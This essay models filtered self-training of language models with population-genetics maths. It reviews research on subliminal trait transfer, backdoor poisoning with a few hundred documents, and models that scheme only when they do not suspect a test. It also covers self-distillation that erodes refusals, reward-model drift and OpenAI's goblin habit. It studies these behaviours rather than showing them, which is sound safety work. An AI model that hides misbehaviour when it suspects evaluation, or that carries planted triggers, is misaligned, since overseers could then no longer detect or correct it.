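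A disposition might also help clean-looking outputs pass the filter, for instance if a model that cares about its score works harder on checked tasks. *Influence of Dominance and Drift on Lethal Mutations in Human Populations* analyses genetic variants that slightly help carriers, and finds that their frequency then hardly depends on the mutation rate. A 1% advantage to carriers holds even a lethal variant at about 1%. In self-training, the gain and the loss wouldn't balance at any level, because *c* stays the same however common the disposition is. With *c* at 1% and the strong filter, an advantage of about 0.3% on the clean-looking outputs would be enough for the disposition to spread.

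### Traits that travel in clean-looking data

Cloud and colleagues showed in a 2026 *Nature* paper that clean outputs can pass on an unwanted disposition, an effect they call subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and kept only the answers that consisted of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those lists. The second copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Broadly misaligned behaviour passed from model to model in the same way.

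The effect depends on the two models starting from the same or nearly the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by *J*Δ. If training penalises the squared difference, one small step moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The component of that step along Δ is proportional to |*J*Δ|², which can't be negative, so imitation moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is, whatever the prompts are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a related result for small steps from a shared start, and Vo, Nguyen and colleagues summarise it in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

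The formulas for selection don't account for this transfer. No output in the training set shows the tendency, so its share after filtering is zero, yet the next model has it. The main condition for it is that the next model shares its starting weights with the model that wrote its data, which is usually true in self-training.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the signal has any meaning that a careful reader could find. For example, an owl-loving model might favour numbers associated with owls. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama, whereas noise should have weakened a signal that relied on learned associations. Accidental quirks of the weights therefore seem to carry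 much of the signal, and only a model with the same quirks can pick it up.

### Ten generations of number sequences

Cloud and colleagues studied a single step. Vo and colleagues repeated it to see whether the trait would last. They worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and built each lineage as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 90 questions and answers in which every answer named the owl. This copy was the teacher, or generation 0.
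2. The teacher continued 30,000 short number sequences, and a filter kept only the answers made up of digits, spaces and punctuation.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers that survived. This was generation 1, which wrote the numbers for generation 2, and so on up to generation 10.

Because every generation restarted from the original model, a preference for owls could reach it only through the numbers.

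Vo and colleagues then asked each model 20 new questions that called for choosing an animal, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. They also built a probe that compares a model's internal activity with the original model's and measures how far it has moved in the direction that fine-tuning on owls moved the teachers. To keep the test fair, they scored each lineage along a direction built from the other two lineages' teachers.

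| Average of three lineages | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl mentions, default system prompt | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Owl mentions, empty system prompt | 80% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Probe score relative to the teacher, default system prompt | 1 | about 0.75 | about 0.58 |

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so the 21.1% rate of owl mentions after ten generations is a real effect. The steepest drop came at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, owl mentions fell by about 10% per generation (a loss rate *v* of 0.1). The decline slowed from about 14% per generation in the first few to 7% in the last few. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would vanish or settle at some lower level.

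The probe's score fell more slowly than the behaviour did. It was about 0.58 of the teacher's score at two of the three tracked layers and 0.47 at the other. These figures aren't shares of outputs, so 0.58 doesn't mean that 58% of the preference remained. But someone who only counted owl mentions would probably have overestimated how far the models had returned to their original state.

The second row of the table matters most for filtering. Vo and colleagues had trained every generation with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before a conversation. When they replaced it with an empty one, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, so a filter that ran under the empty prompt would have found nothing. The probe still gave a positive reading on every question.

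To check whether the trait was still present, the researchers took the difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation model and the original, and added it to the original model's activity while it wrote. With an empty system prompt, this made the original model mention owls in 19% of its answers. Adding the differences from two comparison lineages produced no mentions of owls. The change from ten rounds of training on numbers was therefore enough to produce the behaviour in a context where the tenth-generation models themselves never showed it.

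A developer couldn't easily use this probe as a filter, because building it required the original teachers. The probe can also mislead. In a lineage that had failed to pass on the trait, it still read 15–18% of the teacher's value under the default prompt.

That failed lineage shows how a filter can stop a trait it can't detect, by leaving too few examples to pass the trait on. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in random seed, and all eight mentioned owls in every test answer. But the format filter kept between 1.5% and 96.5% of their number sequences, depending on the teacher. At 1.5%, only 444 examples were left, and the trait died out. When the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to 444 examples, owl mentions in the next model fell from 37% to 4%, close to the original model's 2.5% on the same questions.

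The three lineages are not typical. The researchers chose two of the three seeds because their teachers kept so much data, so the rates of decline describe only these chains.

### Attempts to remove the signal

A model's preference can sometimes survive filtering in ordinary text as well as in number sequences. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences. A judge discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. When the animal was the dolphin, a fresh copy of the model trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The gap was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for wolves and elephants, and not clearly different from zero for owls.

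The meaning of the text made little difference. When the dolphin-loving model paraphrased insults to dolphins, the next model still chose dolphins 18 points more often.

Other experiments, which Hadley and Gultepe cite, found that shuffling the numbers or rewording the data destroys the signal. Both findings could hold if a model adds its own signal when it paraphrases a text, while rewording by another source disturbs the signal already there. A developer might therefore have an unrelated model rewrite the outputs, though this risks introducing that model's habits.

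Another approach is to look for the examples that cause the behaviour, whatever they seem to be about. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, usually by comparing the changes each would make to the model's weights. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested this on preferences for three animals in each of three open models. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the highest-scoring examples brought a preference for dogs below its original level. It worked much less well for elephants in the same model, and in another model it hardly worked for any animal except dogs.

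Ignoring individual tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads) worked better than ignoring whole examples. The best method used tokens on which teachers with different favourite animals would have disagreed, but that requires having those other teachers. Attribution also requires knowing which behaviour to look for. It might therefore give a filter a positive but unreliable *s* against a known tendency.

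The main objection to this research is that the effect may depend on a particular training method. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, whose rank limits how complicated a change it can make. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. Some models that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in about 50% of answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 13% under an empty prompt. The rate before training was about 9%.

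Vo and colleagues used a rank of 16, so this objection applies to their lineages. They note that another group also found the effect only with low-rank training, but took the low rank to be how the effect works instead of a reason to dismiss it. Either way, a developer who trains all the weights has less reason to worry about these results, but one who uses LoRA, which is common because it takes less compute, can't rule the effect out.

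### When a few hundred examples are enough

A filter can also remove most examples of a tendency and still leave enough for the next model to learn it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in the training data of 72 models. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents weren't enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

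Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

If the number of bad examples matters rather than their share *p*, a low *p* can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a model generates a million outputs and 10,000 of them show an unwanted behaviour in some narrow context. A filter that catches 97.5% of these, with no false alarms, has an *s* of 0.975 and cuts the share from 1% to about 0.025%, but it still leaves 250 examples. The exact threshold will differ for other behaviours. Keeping more outputs helps only when the tendency depends on the share. Here it would make matters worse, because the number of bad examples grows with the size of the training set.

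Whether a model learns a tendency probably depends on the share of examples that show it when clean examples contradict them, and on the count when they don't. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model to copy the frequencies in its training data for each context. In Souly and colleagues' data, gibberish followed the trigger every time, so its share within that context was 100%, however much clean text the model trained on elsewhere. The model only needed enough examples to learn that the context existed. A tendency with no trigger has to compete with clean answers to the same kinds of prompt, so its share should matter.

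The limited evidence on untriggered tendencies supports this. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that models given continued training on a mixture of true and false statements preferred the false version on 5–9% of questions when the poison ratio was 0.1, and on 27–33% when it was 0.5. The preference rose with the proportion of false material but stayed below it, and it changed in sudden jumps during training.

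Two experiments on triggers help separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) studied agents that make hidden calls to outside tools. It found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a model learned the behaviour, while the amount of clean data determined whether the model limited the behaviour to the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found much the same in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers taught the network to read any digit with a certain mark as a 7. When it trained only on marked digits, it also read 83.5% of the unmarked digits from 0 to 4 as 7s. Adding clean digits to the training data stopped this, but the network still read marked digits as 7s.

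This suggests that filtering itself risks turning a general tendency into a conditional one that the filter can no longer detect. Suppose a model flatters users on every topic, but the filter detects flattery only in discussions of their work. After filtering, the training set contains honest answers about work and flattering answers about everything else. The next model could learn from this data to flatter users on every topic except their work.

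A few examples aren't always enough. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after reinforcement learning when a 4-billion-parameter model had been poisoned at rates of 0.01% or below. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their triggers, much as a loss rate would. They didn't test whether the behaviour would survive the training normally used to turn a language model into an assistant.

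### Models that suspect a test

A scheming model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks anyone is checking. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published joint measurements of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it may be in a test. They trained models not to act covertly. Afterwards, the models acted covertly much less often, but they also more often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. Further experiments indicated that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement, since models acted covertly less often when they believed they were in a test.

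For a filter, *c* is then the fraction of would-be scheming that occurs on prompts the model treats as real. Self-training prompts are often short, artificial and easy to check, so *c* could be low from the start.

Selection can then lower *c* further. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs come from a disposition to scheme. In half of these the model fails to notice the test and schemes openly, and in the other half it notices and behaves well. The strong filter acts only on the open half. After ten rounds, open scheming falls from 1% of outputs to 0.05%, while the hidden half stays at about 1%. The developer sees a drop of about 95%, but more than half of the disposition remains. The filter has in effect selected for recognising tests, and *c* has fallen from 50% to about 4.5%.

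This calculation assumes that training on the well-behaved outputs passes on the disposition. That might happen if the training set includes reasoning in which the model decides to behave because someone may be watching. It might also happen through subliminal learning, though nobody has shown that subliminal learning can transmit anything as complicated as scheming. If the well-behaved outputs pass on only good behaviour, the disposition survives only through the starting weights.

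No published study appears to have tracked a deceptive disposition through several rounds of filtered self-training. Roe and colleagues included misalignment among the traits they studied, but their models had no filter to evade and no reason to hide anything. Vo and colleagues' models had a harmless preference and no aim to conceal.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) report the nearest result on a safety-relevant behaviour in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher is given an extra cue, and the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token without the cue. The updated student then becomes the next teacher. The experiments used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models at first refused or answered safely, and cues as innocent as the word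 "Excellent".

Over many updates, the models largely stopped refusing. On a benchmark of 440 other unsafe requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. The higher figures come from the stage of training where the models scored worst. A cue that told the model not to help caused no such rise. When the student, rather than the teacher, wrote the training text, the same cue raised compliance to around 50%.

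A filter could have caught much of this, because the models' answers to the 20 requests would have become harmful as training went on. It would have had more trouble with another version of the experiment, in which the researchers trained only on answers to harmless prompts. Compliance with unsafe requests still rose to 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. The researchers had selected those prompts using an already misaligned model, and randomly generated harmless prompts had no such effect. So this probably wouldn't happen often by accident, but when it does, a filter that checks only the training outputs has almost nothing to reject.

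## Filters whose judgement changes from round to round

If a filter's error rates stay constant, a developer can measure them once and predict the filter's effect many rounds ahead. In practice, *d* and *f* can change for at least three reasons. A filter removes the obvious cases first, so those that remain are harder to catch. The model's outputs may become unlike the ones the filter was built for. And if developers retrain the filter on the lineage's outputs, it may pick up the lineage's bias.

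The odds formula still works when the rates change, as long as each round has its own relative fitness:

odds after *t* rounds = starting odds × *w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *wₜ*

The difficulty is that a developer who has measured only *w*₁ doesn't know the rest.

### When the obvious cases go first

Suppose the tendency is flattery, and 2% of outputs show it, half of them blatantly and half subtly. The filter detects 80% of the blatant flattery and 6% of the subtle flattery, and wrongly rejects 5% of clean outputs. Its average detection rate is 43% and its *s* is 0.40, so at first it selects more strongly than the strong filter from the earlier example.

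| Rounds completed | Blatant | Subtle | Total | Average *d* in the next round | *s* in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 2.00% | 43% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.21% | 1.00% | 1.21% | 19% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.99% | 1.03% | 9.2% | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.009% | 0.98% | 0.99% | 6.7% | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.002% | 0.97% | 0.97% | 6.2% | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.0004% | 0.96% | 0.96% | 6.0% | 0.011 |

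The filter still treats each kind of flattery as it did at the start, but the mix of kinds has changed. A developer who assumed a constant 43% would expect a share of 0.16% after five rounds, about a sixth of the true figure. Halving the remaining share would take about 65 more rounds.

R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection describes this effect. In its version for separate generations, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. Fitness here is the pass rate, which is 20% for one kind of flattery and 94% for the other, with an average of 57% and a variance of 0.137. Dividing 0.137 by 0.57 gives an increase of 0.24, so the average pass rate rises to 81% and detection falls from 43% to 19%. Average detection cannot rise if each kind keeps its own detection rate and retraining copies the filtered data faithfully.

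The filter's records would overstate progress. Per 10,000 outputs, it catches 86 flattering ones in the first round and about 6 in the sixth, a drop of 93%, but flattery itself falls by only 52%. Someone has to examine a sample of the outputs that passed to see this discrepancy.

The problem gets worse if retraining reintroduces flattery. Suppose each round of retraining turns one in every 2,000 clean outputs into blatant flattery and another into subtle flattery. A filter that always caught 43% of flattering outputs would hold the total at about 0.25%, but this filter would let it climb from 2% to about 5%, nearly all of it subtle.

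### When the outputs move away from the filter

In that example, each kind of output had a fixed detection rate. Training can also lead a model to produce outputs that are new to its filter. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns from the outputs of one version of the language model. Training on its scores then changes the language model, so the reward model has to score outputs unlike those it learned from.

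In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school maths problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After one round, the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers, up from 65.1%. If we treat wrong answers as the unwanted tendency, *d* fell from 35% to 9% while *f* stayed near 4%, so *s* fell from 0.32 to 0.06.

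A judge with frozen weights became similarly lenient, so the answers caused the leniency. Judges not used in the training also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *s* fell from 0.40 to 0.18. The sorting effect described above may explain part of the decline, because training on accepted answers favours errors that already passed.

These figures come from a setting that makes the problem likely. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%, and found much less inflation where accuracy was high. When a Gemma model went through the same process, two of five runs showed no rise in accepted errors. Still, a developer who measured *s* before the first round could have had the wrong value by the second.

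### Where a fixed but biased verifier leads

Even a verifier that never changes can lead a model somewhere its developer didn't intend. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out the destination for linear regression, which predicts a number *y* as a weighted sum of inputs *x*. The true weights are θ\*. The verifier has its own idea of the weights, θ_c, which they call its knowledge centre, and accepts an example if

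|*y* − *x*ᵀθ_c| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + σ_c

The verifier accepts *y* if it is close enough to what the verifier would have predicted. The radius *r* sets how strict the verifier is, and σ_c allows for noise. The distance between θ_c and θ\* is the verifier's bias. The theory assumes that this distance is no greater than *r*, that the verifier stays fixed and answers only yes or no, and that the inputs follow a convenient regular design. The model first learns from real data, then retrains each round only on its own accepted outputs.

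The early rounds can improve the model. Some of the error in a model fitted to a small real dataset is random, and rejecting outputs that the verifier rates as implausible reduces it. This filtering also adds bias by pulling the model towards the verifier's centre. The model improves if the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias, which requires a fairly accurate verifier and enough accepted outputs.

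Over many rounds, the pull towards the centre wins. Yi and colleagues prove that after *k* rounds the expected squared distance between the model's weights and θ_c is at most

ρ²ᵏ × (the expected squared distance at the start) + sampling noise

where ρ is less than 1. The first term shrinks towards zero, and the noise does too if the number of accepted outputs keeps growing. The model therefore converges to the verifier's centre. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

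Suppose the true value of a single weight is 10, the verifier's centre is 9.5 and the model starts at 11. If each round closes 30% of the distance to the centre, the model moves to 10.55, 10.24, 10.01, 9.86 and 9.75, and eventually converges to 9.5. The final error is half the original, but the model was much closer to the truth after three rounds. If the centre were 8, the final error would be twice the original.

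Similarly, a verifier that slightly favours flattery would increase flattery in the long run, no matter how many errors of other kinds it removed.

In a 60-round simulation with a biased verifier, the estimates converged to the verifier's centre as predicted. Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 real handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its outputs that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, image quality improved quickly, then levelled off close to that of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off early or declined.

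Their language experiment is a weaker test of the long-run claim. A 135-million-parameter model summarised news articles for 15 rounds, and in each round a filter kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose and then stabilised, but they hardly changed without filtering. The researchers used the same word-overlap measure to select summaries and to evaluate the model, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a bias in that measure. They also acknowledge that language may have no single true model to recover.

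### When developers retrain the judge

A developer might retrain an outdated filter on the latest outputs, but this can give the filter the lineage's bias even if the people or models who label the outputs don't share it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model so that its better answers tended to contain a particular keyword. A reward model trained on preferences between its answers scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9% of matched pairs, although the labeller preferred the version without it in 79.4% of cases in a similar test.

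Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse what happens when developers keep retraining the reward model in this way. They treat the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The language model, with weights θ, is the leader. The reward model is the follower, and it settles on the weights φ\*(θ) that best fit the labels on the language model's current outputs. If *J* is the training objective, its slope has two parts:

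d*J*/dθ = ∂*J*/∂θ + (∂*J*/∂φ) × (dφ\*/dθ)

Ordinary training follows only the first part and so treats the reward model as fixed. The second part, called parameter steering, captures how the current outputs will change the reward model when it is next retrained.

The proposed correction, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), puts the missing part back. An exact calculation is too expensive for a large model. For a reward model that learns numerical ratings, the approximate version adds to each output's reward a term proportional to

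−(*r* − *U*) × ‖∇*r*‖²

Here *r* is the reward model's rating (no longer the verifier's radius), *U* is the output's true value, and ‖∇*r*‖² measures how far retraining on the output would move its rating. An overrated output gets a penalty because the next retraining would lower its rating, and an underrated one gets a bonus.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that without this term the language model exploits the reward model's errors, and that retraining the reward model on the resulting outputs reinforces those errors. They call this alignment collapse. It isn't obvious why retraining would reinforce the errors, since accurate labels on those outputs should correct them. In the paper's small experiments, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values. Such a model may be able to correct one error only by making another.

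In one of those experiments, a model had to find the best point in a ten-dimensional space, using a reward model that kept only its last 50 rated examples. With standard training, the model approached the point and then drifted away, while with FPO it reached the point.

The researchers also ran 500 iterations with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which wrote eight candidate answers to each prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. A frozen Llama model supplied the preference labels. On 817 questions that test truthfulness, a separate judge preferred the FPO model's answer to the standard model's in 63.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. But this version of FPO used the labelling model when choosing among candidates, and standard training didn't, so some of the advantage may come from the extra information.

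A more practical version estimates the error from the reward model's history. If the latest retraining lowered an answer's rating, the reward model had probably been overrating it. This version won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, a win rate of 54.6% excluding ties. That is a small advantage, and a comparison between two methods doesn't show how far standard training had collapsed.

FPO also depends on where *U* comes from. Outside a simulation, nobody knows an output's true value, so *U* has to come from labels given by people or other models. If those labels overrate flattery, the correction gives a bonus to flattering outputs that the reward model hasn't yet learned to overrate. The correction protects against the reward model's departures from its labels, but not against errors in the labels.

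Wolf and colleagues found more encouraging results for retraining. They ran four iterations with a 410-million-parameter language model and much smaller reward models, each time collecting fresh labels from a fixed 7-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for human judgement. The language model exploited its reward model less with each iteration, though the gains levelled off after about three iterations and some exploitation remained.

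The choice of data and starting weights made a large difference. The best results came from training each reward model on all the preference data collected so far and restarting the language model from its original checkpoint. A language model that continued from its latest weights never recovered after exploiting its reward model in the early rounds.

The two sets of results are compatible because the setups differed. Wolf and colleagues' best pipeline kept all its old labels and restarted the language model, whereas the small experiment that collapsed kept only recent data and continued training the same policy. Retraining the judge on a lineage's outputs therefore seems useful when the labels come from outside the lineage and the judge's training data still includes old mistakes. If the judge's own lineage also supplies the labels, nothing in the loop corrects a shared bias.

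### When successive selectors disagree

A model's outputs may also pass through several hands before they return as training data. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, describe a loop with two curators. The Owner, meaning the developer, selects outputs to train the next model. The Public then chooses which of that model's outputs to share and keep, and these join the data for later rounds. Each curator picks output *x* from a random pool with probability

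e^*r*(*x*) / (sum of e^*r* over the pool)

where *r* is now that curator's own reward function. The theory assumes that these preferences never change and that each new model copies the Owner's selection perfectly.

Falahati and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how the curators' favourite outputs relate:

- If both have the same favourites, everything else disappears, and a single shared favourite leaves the model producing only that.
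- If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives.
- If they have no favourites in common, the Owner decides which outputs survive, and the Public can only choose among the Owner's favourites.

They also prove that when the favourites differ, no process of this kind can simultaneously keep some outputs that only one side favours, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting point.

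In this model, the Owner has an advantage because the next version copies what the Owner selected, while the Public's choices enter the data pool only afterwards. If both curators instead filtered every training set before retraining, their pass rates would multiply and the order wouldn't matter. Suppose the Owner's favourite passes the Owner's filter 90% of the time and the Public's 10%, the Public's favourite has the reverse rates, and a compromise passes each filter 50% of the time. Each favourite would pass both filters 9% of the time and the compromise 25%, so the compromise would take over.

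The same difference matters for an unwanted tendency. Suppose a developer uses the strong filter (*d* = 30%, *f* = 5%) against flattery, but users behave like the biased judge from earlier (*d* = 5%, *f* = 30%). Their values of *w* are 0.74 and 1.36, which multiply to exactly 1 before rounding, so flattery stays at 2% if both filter every training set. In Falahati and colleagues' model, flattery would instead disappear if none of the Owner's favourite outputs contained it. A developer who trains on user feedback therefore needs to know how much of the users' selection reaches the next model.

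A simulation with points on a plane produced the three predicted outcomes. In an experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, the curators preferred different sentence lengths. When they disagreed completely, the average sentence length settled at about four words. The paper gives the Owner's preferred range as 1–3 words in the text but 3–4 in a figure caption, and only the caption's range fits the claim that the Owner's preference prevailed.

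### The goblin habit in deployed models

In one documented case, selection on a verbal habit changed direction between generations of a deployed model. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The reward for the Nerdy personality had favoured such words. OpenAI later removed that reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, which turned selection against the habit.

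OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have spread the verbal tic. Training rewards a playful style that sometimes includes the tic, and fine-tuning on the resulting outputs reinforces it.

The habit continued after OpenAI retired Nerdy, the personality that had encouraged it, in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did even without the Nerdy prompt. This is weak evidence of how well the later filter works, because GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, to curb the habit.

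The many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data make the loop plausible, but OpenAI didn't report how much they contributed. Reinforcement learning could have spread the habit from Nerdy to other prompts without reuse of outputs. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the examples containing creature words and one without, would distinguish between the two explanations.

OpenAI's first investigation looked at verbal tics in general, including "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had noticed them. A later search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were less conspicuous parts of the same habit. A filter built only on "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed outputs that used only the other creatures, much as the filter in the worked example misses subtle flattery. Adding every animal to the list would have raised false alarms, since most of the model's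 mentions of frogs were legitimate.

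## Forecasting a short run with all three forces

Many self-training projects stop after a few rounds. Much of population genetics describes what happens after hundreds or thousands of generations, which can be a poor guide to such short runs. With 10,000 outputs per round, the weak filter from the running example (*d* = 6%, *f* = 5%) has an *Ns* of about 105, so its effect far outweighs drift in the long run. But over ten rounds, chance typically moves the tendency's share about twice as far as the filter does.

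### When the filter's effect exceeds the noise

A filter pushes the share in the same direction every round, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of rounds, *T*. Sampling errors go both ways and partly cancel, so their total grows only with √*T*. Early in a run, sampling errors therefore tend to move the share more than a weak filter does.

*Emergent frequency-dependent selection predicts mutation outcomes in complex ecological communities* (2025) writes the change in a variant's frequency over a short interval as the sum of these two parts. For a tendency that a filter disfavours, the filter's part is a fall of about

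*Tsp*(1 − *p*)

and the typical random change is

√(*Tp*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

as long as the share stays close to *p*. The filter's part is larger when

*s* > 1/√(*TNp*(1 − *p*))

For ten rounds of 10,000 outputs and a share of 2%, the right-hand side is about 0.023. The strong filter (*d* = 30%, *f* = 5%) has an *s* of 0.26, more than ten times that value. The weak filter has an *s* of 0.0105, less than half that value. To match the noise, the weak filter would need about 46 rounds of 10,000 outputs, or ten rounds of about 46,000.

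The table gives the smallest *s* that meets the condition at a share of 2%, next to the long-run crossover between drift and selection.

| Outputs kept per round | After one round | After ten rounds | Long run, 1/(2*N*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.071 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.00005 |
| 100,000 | 0.023 | 0.0071 | 0.000005 |

Rare tendencies have the highest thresholds. With ten rounds of 10,000 outputs, *s* must exceed 0.0063 for a tendency found in half of all outputs, but 0.1 for a tendency found in one output in a thousand. So as a filter makes a tendency rarer, its further effect becomes harder to see. *Important role of genetic drift in rapid polygenic adaptation* reports something similar for genes that each have a small effect on a trait. Soon after the environment changes, a variant shifts in the favoured direction only if its effect multiplied by *p*(1 −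 *p*) is large enough.

Keeping old data in the training set slows the run but doesn't improve its ratio of signal to noise. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, considers a body of text in which each generation replaces a fraction α with *M* freshly generated words. One round's change has a variance of α²*p*(1 − *p*)/*M*, so the typical error is α times what full replacement would give. A filter that acts on the fresh text also moves the total only α times as far, so signal and noise shrink by the same factor.

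Simulations support the square roots in the condition. Guerrero Montero and Blythe (2023), in *Self-contained Beta-with-Spikes approximation for inference under a Wright–Fisher model*, simulated histories in which selection began halfway through, and measured how strong it had to be for a statistical test to detect it half the time. The required strength fell roughly as 1/√*N* and 1/√*T*, and was about 0.06 for a population of 2,000 over 20 generations.

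They also analysed three yeast mutations already identified as beneficial from other evidence, using populations that evolved for 1,000 generations. The estimated selection coefficients were 0.009 to 0.019 per five-generation step, close to the weak filter's value per round. Two of the mutations were clearly distinguishable from drift, and the third narrowly failed the test.

The same comparison can also show that selection acted. *The Evolution of Sex Ratio Distorter Suppression* examined gene variants that rose from no more than about 4% of a butterfly population's gene copies to over 20% in about 50 generations. In a population of 500, three typical drift errors came to about 12 percentage points, so drift alone was an unlikely explanation. For a tendency that starts at 2%, three typical errors over ten rounds of 10,000 outputs come to 1.3 points, so it would have to fall below about 0.7%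 to pass an equally strict test.

### How long removal takes

A filter can have a larger effect than the noise and still remove the tendency slowly. Each round multiplies the odds of the tendency by 1 − *s*, so the log odds fall in a straight line. Biologists use that line to measure selection. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* fits it to the proportions of two bacterial strains competing inside cultured fly cells, and *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* defines the selection coefficient as its slope, in units of 1/time.

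When *s* is small, the slope is about −*s* per round, so the odds take about 1/*s* rounds to fall by a factor of *e*, to about 37% of their original value. That is 95 rounds for the weak filter. For the strong filter, 1/*s* gives 3.8 rounds, but the exact figure is 3.3. Going from 2% to 0.1% takes three such falls, so the weak filter needs about 285 rounds.

Geneticists usually call selection strong when it is strong compared with drift. *How deterministic trajectories and their fluctuations underlie allele-frequency statistics* (2026) points out that a variant under strong selection in this sense can still take hundreds or thousands of generations to change in frequency.

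Drift is slow too. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) puts its timescale at about *N* generations. A rare variant at frequency *p* needs only about *Np* generations for drift to change its frequency by an amount comparable to *p*, which here is 200 rounds. Ten rounds are short by either measure, so the fastest-acting force causes most of the change in them.

### Ten rounds from 2%

In the running example, that force is selection under the strong filter and reintroduction under the weak one. Suppose again that the tendency starts at 2%, that each round keeps 10,000 independent outputs, and that *u* is 0.001 with no loss rate. The expected share follows from filtering and then retraining, as before. For the noise, Guerrero Montero and Blythe give a recursion for the variance, and with reintroduction added it becomes approximately

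*V*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *u*)² × [*p*′(1 − *p*′)/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*g*²*V*ₜ]

Here *p*′ is the expected share after filtering, and *g* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *sp*)² is the factor by which the filter multiplies a small deviation in the share. The first term in the brackets is the new sampling error, and the second is the error carried over from earlier samples.

The results below illustrate three invented filters. They aren't measurements of any model.

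| Filter | Expected share after ten rounds | Typical noise | Range for about 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
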